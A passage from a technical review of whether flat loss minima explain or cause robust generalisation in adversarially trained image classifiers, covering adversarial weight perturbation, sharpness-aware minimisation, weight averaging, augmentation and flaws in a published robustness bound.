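Networks with equal robust training loss can differ in robust training error. In the study by Stutz and colleagues, the network with the strongest label smoothing had a robust training loss of 0.47 and misclassified 8.0% of altered training images. The network with a batch size of 16 had almost the same loss but misclassified 24.5%. The experiment should therefore also compare networks with equal robust training error. Among such networks, the gap and the test error give the same ranking, so it does not matter which of the two an indicator is tested against.

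Comparisons also need to control for the learning rate. Feng and Paudice found that once sharpness began to oscillate in adversarial training, the robust loss oscillated too, while continuing to fall over longer periods. The initial rise in sharpness lasted longest at the smallest learning rate. Two networks could therefore have the same loss but be at different stages, and a single snapshot might be taken at a peak or trough in sharpness. Averaging sharpness over several consecutive snapshots, and comparing only networks with the same current learning rate, would reduce this problem.

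With 50 networks at each loss level, the standard error of τ would be about 0.1 if there were no relationship, which is precise enough to tell the two views apart. If flatness is a reliable indicator in its own right, flatter networks should have clearly lower robust test error at all three levels, even when flatness is measured on training images. If Kim and colleagues are right, the τ for flatness should be near zero or negative, and networks with larger input gradients should have smaller gaps. If flatness predicts the gap only when all three levels are combined, it mainly measures how closely a network has fitted its training data, and robust training loss measures that with much less computation.

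## Whether making minima flatter improves robust generalisation

Among networks with similar robust training loss, average-case flatness barely predicts the robust generalisation gap. Flatness might still help every network a little but rank networks badly, because other differences between them matter more. Even a strong correlation would not show that flatness reduces the gap, since a close fit to the training data might produce both a sharp loss surface and a large gap. To find out whether flatness matters, researchers have to change it and measure the effect on robustness. Several training methods change flatness, although each of them changes other things too.

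### Adversarial weight perturbation

The most direct attempt is adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the robust loss at the current weights. Their method minimises it at the worst weights nearby:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\ L_{\text{rob}}(w+v)$$

Here $v_l$ is the change to layer $l$, and $\gamma$ limits it relative to the size of that layer's weights. The loss at $w+v$ equals the robust loss at $w$ plus the rise from $w$ to $w+v$, so training has to keep both terms low. Suppose one minimum has a robust training loss of 0.3 and a curvature of 100, while another has a loss of 0.5 and a curvature of 4. A shift of 0.1 in the weights raises the first loss to 0.8 and the second to 0.52. Weight perturbation therefore favours the second minimum, which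 fits the training data less well and which ordinary adversarial training would rank below the first.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack a batch of images with ten steps of PGD, using the current weights $w$.
2. Compute how the loss on the altered images responds to the weights, and move every layer one step in the direction that raises the loss, within the limit. The weights are now $w+v$.
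3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the same altered images at $w+v$.
4. Restore the original weights and apply that gradient to them:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w+v)$$

Each image gets its own alteration, but the whole batch shares one weight change. The extra work adds about 8% to the training time.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on PreAct ResNet-18s with the usual limit of 8/255 and twenty steps of PGD. The table gives robust test accuracy at the best epoch and at the end of training:

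| Data | Best, plain training | Best, with weight perturbation | End, plain training | End, with weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.4% | 59.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 55.4% | 44.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 30.7% | 20.8% | 30.3% |

(The best CIFAR-10 values come from a separate comparison with $\gamma=0.005$. The other runs with weight perturbation used 0.01.)

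Much of the gain at the end of training comes from avoiding robust overfitting, which early stopping also prevents. The gain at the best epoch is smaller but more interesting, because early stopping cannot explain it.

The gains also hold under AutoAttack. On wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, weight perturbation raised robust accuracy for every method that Wu and colleagues tried:

| Training method | Without weight perturbation | With weight perturbation |
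|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.6% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| MART | 51.1% | 54.2% |
| Pre-training on other images | 54.9% | 57.4% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.5% | 60.1% |

### Changing the size and direction of the weight change

Even within one method, a flatter loss surface does not always improve test robustness. As Wu and colleagues increased $\gamma$, the surface became flatter and the robust generalisation gap shrank. Test robustness improved clearly for $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005, but at 0.02, which gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

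They also replaced the harmful weight changes with random ones. Random changes of up to 30% of the size of the weights left the surface as sharp as before and hardly improved robustness, which is what one would expect if flatness were the cause. But random changes as large as the weights flattened the surface about as much as harmful changes of 0.5%, and test robustness fell. Wu and colleagues explain that such large changes make a network hard to train. Even so, the two methods produced similarly flat surfaces, at least in random directions, and only the harmful changes made the network more robust.

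Taking five or ten steps instead of one to search for the worst weight change gave almost the same test robustness. The benefit therefore does not seem to depend on finding the true worst case.

### Flatness without adversarial training

Sharpness-aware minimisation, introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), applies the same idea to unaltered images. It finds a small weight change that raises the loss on these images, computes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original weights. Adversarial weight perturbation is in effect this method combined with adversarial training.

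Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that it makes networks somewhat harder to attack, even though training includes no adversarial examples. Their PreAct ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 faced ten steps of PGD at limits much smaller than usual:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 1/255 | Robust accuracy, limit 2/255 |
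|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| Sharpness-aware | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, limit 1/255 | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% |

Sharpness-aware training takes about twice as much compute as standard training, while adversarial training with ten attack steps takes roughly ten times as much. It also does not reduce clean accuracy, so Wei and colleagues recommend it as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy is the priority. It is a weak substitute, because the network in the table has a robust accuracy of only 15.6% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Its robust accuracy can be at most 15.6% at the usual limit of 8/255, since that limit also allows all the smaller changes.

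Their explanation relies on a similarity between changing a network's inputs and changing its weights, not on a smaller generalisation gap. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Changing the input by $\delta$ shifts the result by $W\delta$, and changing the weights by $\Delta$ shifts it by $\Delta x$, so a network that tolerates one kind of shift may tolerate the other. They also analysed a linear classifier with one dependable feature and many weakly informative ones that an attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware training both put relatively more weight on the dependable feature. If the attacker can cancel half of the average signal in each weak feature, adversarial training doubles that relative weight. Sharpness-aware training increases it only in proportion to the square of the permitted weight change, so the increase is very small when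 the permitted change is small.

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used AutoAttack with a small limit on the total length of the alteration. Sharpness-aware training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.7% to 51.8%. A network trained with the Adam optimiser reached 13.9%, so switching between two ordinary optimisers changed robust accuracy almost as much as sharpness-aware training did. Robustness to such small alterations is easy to shift, and improvements in it are weak evidence about robustness at the usual limit.

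### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights $w'$ are a running average of the weights $w$ during training:

$$w'\leftarrow\tau w'+(1-\tau)w$$

With $\tau=0.99$, for example, the weights from 100 updates ago count about 37% as much as the latest ones. People use the averaged copy after training. Since it does not feed back into training, any gain comes from where the average lies in weight space, not from a change to the training objective.

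*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that weight averaging raises robust accuracy, and cites earlier work that attributes this to a flatter robust loss. It also reports that averaging does not prevent robust overfitting. After the learning rate is cut, the average includes more and more overfitted weights and becomes less robust. Averaging still helped when extra training images had eliminated robust overfitting, so its benefit does not come only from acting like early stopping.

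*Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) offers a competing explanation, that weight averaging acts like an ensemble. Combining several networks is an old remedy for overfitting when data are scarce, but training several networks adversarially takes a lot of compute. Averaging weights from different points in one run gives some of the same benefit with much less compute. On this account, flatness may accompany the gain without causing it.

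Flattening methods have been standard for some years. In 2023 Kim and colleagues noted that plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART had reached high robustness with additions such as adversarial weight perturbation. It is less clear how much the leading defences of 2026 still depend on weight perturbation or averaging.

### Augmentation as a route to flatness

Data augmentation can also flatten the loss, although it changes the images instead of the weights. Yoo and Yoon (2025) give a theoretical reason in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. If an augmentation can produce every image within some small distance of the original, a network that fits all these copies perfectly has a low loss everywhere within that distance of each training image. Under their assumptions, any small weight change affects the output for an image in the same way as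 some small change to that image, so the loss also stays low around the trained weights. They conclude that the sharpest perfect fit to the augmented data is at least as flat as the sharpest perfect fit to the original data.

They then trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of augmentation, without adversarial training, and attacked them with PGD. The table gives one of their three sharpness measures (lower is flatter) and the error under two kinds of limit, one on the total length of the alteration and one on each pixel value:

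| Augmentation | Sharpness | Error, limit on total length | Error, limit on each pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 0.52 | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 0.37 | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| StyleAugment | 1.14 | 91.1% | 100.0% |

The first three augmentations produce some images very close to the originals, and the last two produce almost none. Yoo and Yoon see the results as closely in line with their theory. The results for blur, noise and similar corruptions mostly are, but the adversarial results are much less favourable. When attacks were limited in how much they could change each pixel, every network failed on nearly every image, and all five augmentations made the error slightly worse. On a small version of ImageNet, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix gave flatter networks but higher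 error even when the limit was on the total length of the perturbation. Augmentation therefore does not replace adversarial training, even when it makes networks flatter.

### Is flatness the cause?

Adversarial weight perturbation provides the best evidence for flatness having a causal role in robust generalisation. It acts on flatness directly, and stronger perturbations produce a flatter loss surface and a smaller robust generalisation gap. Moderate perturbations improve robustness more than early stopping does, and the gains recur across datasets and training methods. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* reports that most methods that address robust overfitting also find flatter minima.

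However, weight perturbation also stops the network from fitting its training data closely. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, about four fifths of the reduction in the robust generalisation gap came from higher error on the training images. The final robust test error was almost the same as for the baseline with early stopping, but only 1,000 test images were used, so a true gain of two percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

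Entropy-SGD also seeks flat regions. In the same study, it fitted the training images about as closely as weight perturbation did and reached a slightly flatter minimum on the average-case measure, but its robust test error was 4.3 points higher. If flatness were what improved robust generalisation, the two methods should have done about equally well.

Wu and colleagues found that weight perturbation also made the weights in the deeper layers smaller, which could help independently of flatness. In standard training, flatness and small weights can conflict. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks to the same training loss with different learning rates. Above a critical rate, higher rates gave flatter networks with larger weights. In some settings the test error was lowest at an intermediate rate, so neither the flattest network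 nor the one with the smallest weights was reliably the best. A closer fit cannot explain this result, because the training loss was equal.

A method can also seek flatness, find it, and generalise well for a different reason. Wen and colleagues constructed a case where this must be so. Each input is a list of $d=30$ values, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. For a two-layer ReLU network with biases in its first layer that fits all $n$ training examples exactly under squared loss, the trace of the Hessian has a simple form and a lower limit:

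$$\text{Tr}(H)=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_w f(x_i;w)\|^2\;\ge\;4\sqrt{d+1}\approx 22.3$$

Two very different networks reach this limit. One uses four hidden units to compute the product correctly for every input. The other has a separate hidden unit for each training example and returns zero for everything else, so it is correct on 100 of about a billion inputs. The two networks are equally flat, so minimising sharpness does not favour the first.

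In experiments with 100 training examples, sharpness-aware minimisation found flatter networks of this kind than gradient descent with a weight penalty did, but the flatter networks generalised much worse. Wen and colleagues then added a simplified normalisation layer. Networks that generalised well and networks that generalised badly could again be equally flat, but this time sharpness-aware minimisation found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led it to that network, and Wen and colleagues do not know what. Without biases or normalisation, every flattest network generalises, given enough data. These experiments used tiny networks and standard training, so they don't show what happens in adversarial weight perturbation. But they do show that a method can minimise sharpness and generalise well without low sharpness being the reason.

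Kim and colleagues remark that flatness measures may be unreliable indicators in adversarial training even if they are useful for improving performance, and Andriushchenko and colleagues take a similar view of standard training. Flatness can be a poor indicator of robust error even when flattening reduces that error. For example, flattening might lower robust error by two points under any training recipe, while recipes differ by ten points for unrelated reasons and the better ones happen to give sharper minima. The flatter networks would then have higher robust error, even though flattening any one network would lower its error.

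Kim and colleagues' pool allows a partial check because weight perturbation was one of its eight settings. Among networks that differed only in that setting, the average τ with the gap was 0.61 for PAC-Bayes flatness on altered images, as supporters of flatness would expect. It was −0.59 for robust training loss, so a looser fit went with a smaller gap about as consistently. For average-case flatness it was −0.21, so the flatter network tended to have the larger gap. The values vary a lot around these averages, and a seventh of the pool had standard training. Still, the averages give no reason to credit flatness rather than the looser fit for the smaller gap. Separating the two would require comparing weight perturbation with a regulariser that holds robust training loss at the same level but leaves the loss surface sharp.

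## What flatness guarantees about adversarial examples

Flattening methods could make a network harder to attack without changing how well its robustness generalises. Wei and colleagues suggested this for sharpness-aware training, because changing a layer's input has much the same effect as changing its weights. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea and gives a bound on how far the loss at a single image can rise when an attacker alters it. The printed bound does not hold in general, and the paper's experiments show that flatness protects an image only against very small changes.

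### Changing the weights instead of the features

Walter and colleagues divide the network into two parts. A feature extractor $\varphi$ turns an image into $m$ numbers, its features. The last layer then multiplies the features by a matrix $w$, which has one row of weights per class, to produce the scores. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, pointed out that changing the features by $A\varphi$, for any matrix $A$, has the same effect on the scores as changing the weights by $wA$:

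$$w\,(\varphi+A\varphi)=(w+wA)\,\varphi$$

For example, features (3, 4) and weights (2, 1) give a score of 10. If an attack lowers the second feature by a quarter, to 3, the score falls to 9. Lowering the second weight by a quarter, to 0.75, also gives 9.

If small changes in the weights barely change the loss, the matching changes in the features barely change it either. However, the same weight change applies to every image, while an attacker can choose a different $A$ for each one. Low average sharpness over a dataset therefore does not protect any particular image. Walter and colleagues measure sharpness one image at a time.

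### Relative sharpness and confidence

Petzka and colleagues designed a flatness measure to go with this identity. It combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the weights in one layer:

$$\kappa_{\text{exact}}=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\text{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

Here $w_s$ is the row of weights for class $s$, and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. The measure does not change when one layer's weights double and another's halve, so it avoids the rescaling objection.

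Walter and colleagues use a simpler upper bound, $\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\text{Tr}(H)$, which they call relative sharpness because larger values mean a sharper loss. Its square root has the same form as one layer's term in Xu and Zhang's index, although Xu and Zhang use the robust loss. For cross-entropy and the last layer, it has a closed form:

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\;\|\varphi(x)\|^2\;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. The sum also appears in the formula of Taleghani and colleagues, and it falls with confidence whether the network is right or wrong. With ten classes, it is 0.9 if the network considers all of them equally likely, but only about 0.02 if it gives one class a probability of 0.99.

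A two-class example shows how confidence alone can flatten the loss. Suppose an image has features (0.1, 0.99) and the two classes have weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The network prefers the first class, because the scores are 0.1 and −0.1. Now multiply all the weights by a factor $s$. The preferred class stays the same, as does the distance of 0.1 to the decision boundary in feature space, but the probabilities change:

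| Factor $s$ | Probability of the first class | Relative sharpness | Loss if the first class is correct | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 88% | 41.6 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 98% | 28.0 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| 50 | 99.995% | 0.45 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 99.9999998% | 0.00008 | 0.000000002 | 20.0 |

Sharpness rises at first because the squared weights grow faster than $p(1-p)$ shrinks. It then drops almost to zero, as Xu and Zhang's index does under the same scaling.

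Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argued that large weights and a low cross-entropy loss should shrink the Hessian. A penalty on large weights should therefore make a network sharper, even if it generalises better. He trained a linear classifier on MNIST digits with penalties of 0, 0.0001 and 0.0005. Validation accuracy rose from 93.5% to 94.0% and then 94.1%, while the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose from 12.3 to 14.2 and then 15.8.

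### From sharpness to a safe radius

Walter and colleagues derive their bound in four steps, each with its own assumptions:

1. **From image to features.** They assume that the feature extractor is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the image, and that the features have length at least $r$. An alteration of total length $\delta$ then changes the features by at most a fraction $\Delta=L\delta/r$ of their length.
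2. **From features to weights.** They rewrite this as a weight change $\Delta wA$, where $A$ preserves lengths.
3. **Expanding the loss.** For small $\Delta$, the loss rises by at most $\Delta\|w\|\|\nabla_w\ell\|+\tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa$ plus a remainder. They assume that training has reached a minimum, and drop the gradient term.
4. **Bounding the remainder.** They assume cross-entropy loss and images of length at most 1, and limit the third derivative of the loss.

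With $k$ classes, the result for an altered image $x'$ is

$$\ell(x')-\ell(x)\;\le\;\frac{L^2\kappa}{2r^2}\,\delta^2+\frac{k\,m\,L^6}{24\,r^3}\,\delta^3$$

A safe radius is the value of $\delta$ at which the right-hand side equals $\tau$, the largest acceptable rise in loss. If the first term dominates, the radius is about $\tfrac{r}{L}\sqrt{2\tau/\kappa}$, so dividing the sharpness by four doubles the radius. (Walter and colleagues' published formula, which contains a cube root, is wrong because they divide the cubic equation by the wrong coefficient.) If the loss after the rise is below $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the correct class still has more than half the probability, so the prediction cannot change.

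Even on these assumptions, the guarantee is local, because it rests on the slope and curvature of the loss at one image, and the remainder grows with distance until it outweighs them. As $\kappa$ goes to zero, the radius grows only to a fixed limit. This limit is inversely proportional to $L^2$, so a feature extractor ten times as sensitive has a limit a hundred times smaller. Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as a tight practical guarantee, and computing $L$ exactly is infeasible for a large network.

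### Flaws in the guarantee

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) showed in September that the third step contains an error. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the individual examples average to zero, but each one can be far from zero.

His counterexample has three training examples with the same input, $x=1$, two from class 1 and one from class 0. The best a network can do is give class 1 a probability of 2/3. For a class-1 example, moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the bound allows. If the largest acceptable rise is 0.0001, the bound certifies a radius of 0.03, yet a change of only 0.01 raises the loss by more than that limit.

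The remainder is also missing a factor of $\|w\|^3$, because the weight change $\Delta wA$ has length $\Delta\|w\|$, not $\Delta$. To see the effect in the two-class example, let the features be the image itself, so that $L=1$, and take $s=50$. Moving the first value from 0.1 to −0.1 crosses the decision boundary and raises the loss from almost zero to 10, but the bound on this rise is only about 0.01. Restoring the gradient term adds just 0.001 to the bound, because the gradient of such a confident network is tiny.

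Relative sharpness can also differ between sets of weights that give the same predictions. Adding the same numbers to every class's row of weights changes all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example with $s=1$, adding (10, 0) to both rows gives (11, 0) and (9, 0). The squared length of the weights rises from 2 to 202, so the network appears 101 times sharper. Opazo proved that $\kappa$ can grow without limit in this way, while the original measure of Petzka and colleagues stays the same. The phrase "not a function" in his title means that the predictions do not determine $\kappa$.

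Subtracting the average row from every row gives the lowest value of $\kappa$ for a given set of predictions. In five ResNets that Opazo trained on CIFAR-10, $\kappa$ started only 10–12% above this minimum and moved closer to it during training, so the problem was small in practice. But some software and textbooks fix one class's row at zero, which doubles $\kappa$ on average.

The ambiguity matters more when $\kappa$ is a training penalty. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions, used a shift to make $\kappa$ a hundred times larger in one network of each pair, and trained both for one step with the penalty. The predictions then differed in every pair. Among the five pairs of fully trainable CIFAR-10 ResNets, some probabilities differed by at least 0.99. When the rows were centred, the predictions in each pair stayed almost identical. A study that penalises $\kappa$ therefore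 does not test the effect of flatness alone.

Opazo also derived a valid bound for any change $d$ in the features:

$$\text{rise in loss}\;\le\;\|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and $D$ is the largest distance between two classes' rows of weights. Adding the same numbers to every row changes neither quantity. Scaling up the weights increases $D$ in proportion, so a network cannot obtain a large certified radius just by becoming very confident. For the two-class example with $s=50$, the bound is about 50, safely above the true rise of 10.

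He tested both bounds on 2,048 test images with each of the five ResNets, moving the features in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For feature changes of up to 0.3%, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term alone predicted. With 0.1 as the largest acceptable rise, the radius based on curvature failed for 24% of the image–network pairs. The new bound held in every test, but while it was almost exact for the smallest changes, it was typically 38 times too high for changes of 1%. Certifying an image instead of its features still requires a reliable value for $L$.

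### Flat regions have edges

Walter and colleagues multiplied the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors between 0.25 and 50. They then measured the loss along the path of a weak attack with a total length of 0.025. The usual limit of 8/255 on each pixel value allows changes almost 70 times as long. The original ResNet-18 still classified 90.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under this weak attack.

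As the factor increased, the loss rose less along most paths, as the theory predicts. With a factor of 50, the loss for a typical image stayed almost constant and then rose abruptly. Flat regions were wider around images where the original network had lower sharpness, although this link was weaker on CIFAR-100. These regions were still too narrow to prevent ordinary attacks from changing the label.

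Walter and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ResNet-18 that they had trained adversarially with ε = 8/255. Its flat regions were about 20 times as wide as the standard network's, but the trace of its Hessian was slightly higher (1.0 against 0.6). The adversarially trained network was much more robust without being flatter by this measure. They attribute the similar curvature to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

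Scaling can also make an attack fail without making the network safer. The standard ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0% under ten steps of PGD with a limit of 8/255. Multiplying the last-layer weights by 100 raised this to 93%, the same as the network's accuracy on unaltered images. But the adversarial examples PGD found for the original network also fooled the scaled networks every time. The scaled loss was so flat around each image that its gradient no longer led PGD to these examples. A robustness test that relies only on gradients can therefore give a network a better score because it is more confident, as the flatness measure does.

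### Following an image through an attack

In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) measured relative sharpness after every step of an attack. They used standard training for a ResNet-18, a WideResNet-28-4, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then attacked the test images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the attack's third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising and then levelled off. All four architectures showed this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in a very flat region.

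The formula for $\kappa$ explains the shape of the curve. With two classes, $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, which is the decision boundary. An attack moves the image to the boundary, where the network is unsure, and then into a flat region where the network is confidently wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the "uncanny valley". Using a single threshold on sharpness, they distinguished clean from attacked images with 92% accuracy for the WideResNet, but they did not test attacks designed to evade it.

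Adversarial training moves the flat valley further from the original image. WideResNets were trained with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked for 20 steps with a limit of 12/255. Sharpness peaked later in the attack for networks trained with larger limits, and when the training limit was above 5/255, the attacked images were still in sharp regions at the end. These images also reached flat regions when the attack ran for 50 steps with a limit of 24/255.

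The effect was weaker in three language models with seven billion parameters each. During an automated attack on the models' safety training, prompts for Vicuna first reached sharper regions and then slowly moved to flatter ones. The pattern was less clear for Guanaco, and prompts for Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions on average.

These measurements concern the clean loss at an altered image, whereas Stutz and colleagues measured the flatness of the robust loss. They found that the robust loss was sharp during robust overfitting, although from the formula for $\kappa$ alone one might expect it to be flat when a network makes confident mistakes under attack. The difference probably arises because their weight changes were far too large for curvature at a point to describe the loss.

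### From single images to the gap

A safe radius around every training image would not guarantee a small robust generalisation gap. If the radius covered every allowed alteration, robust training error would be zero, and the gap would equal the robust test error. Robust overfitting comes close to this case, with low robust training error and much higher robust test error. Safe radii around test images would limit robust test error, but finding them requires the test images.

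To say anything about the gap, a theory must connect the training images to new data. Petzka and colleagues do this by surrounding each training example with a small cloud of similar features. They split the ordinary generalisation gap into two parts:

$$\text{gap}=\underbrace{\text{test loss}-\text{loss over the clouds}}_{\text{how well the clouds represent new data}}+\underbrace{\text{loss over the clouds}-\text{training loss}}_{\approx\;\rho^2\kappa_{\text{exact}}/(2m)}$$

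Here $\rho$ is the size of the clouds relative to the features. Opazo's objection about individual gradients does not apply, because this argument requires only that the average gradient be zero. It does assume that the correct label stays the same throughout each cloud. In experiments with artificial data, the correlation between flatness and the gap disappeared when this assumption failed. On 110 small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, their measure correlated more strongly with the gap than the plain Hessian trace, the weight norm and two other indicators.

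Flatness covers only the second part. The first part depends on how well the training set represents new data, and the general bound on it is very weak. This bound shrinks like $n^{-2/(4+m)}$, where $n$ is the number of training images and $m$ is the number of features. For a ResNet-18 with 512 features and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that factor is 0.96, so even this many images barely reduce the bound.

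Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, take a different route, through the first layer. Because that layer multiplies the image by its weights $W_1$, the gradient of the network's output $f$ with respect to the image is limited by its gradient with respect to those weights:

$$\|\nabla_x f\|\;\le\;\frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|$$

If a network fits its training data exactly under squared loss and its first-layer weights $W_1$ are not too large, a flat minimum means small input gradients on the training images. To extend this to new data, Ma and Ying assume that almost every test image lies close to a training image. The argument fails under cross-entropy, because a confident network can have a flat loss even when its scores change sharply with the input.

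Neither theory bounds the robust generalisation gap. Confidence may even make flatness a misleading indicator. Late in adversarial training, a network becomes nearly certain about its altered training images, which lowers the last layer's curvature on those images just as the gap widens. This could be one reason why Kim and colleagues, who measured average-case flatness on training images, found that flatter networks tended to have larger gaps.
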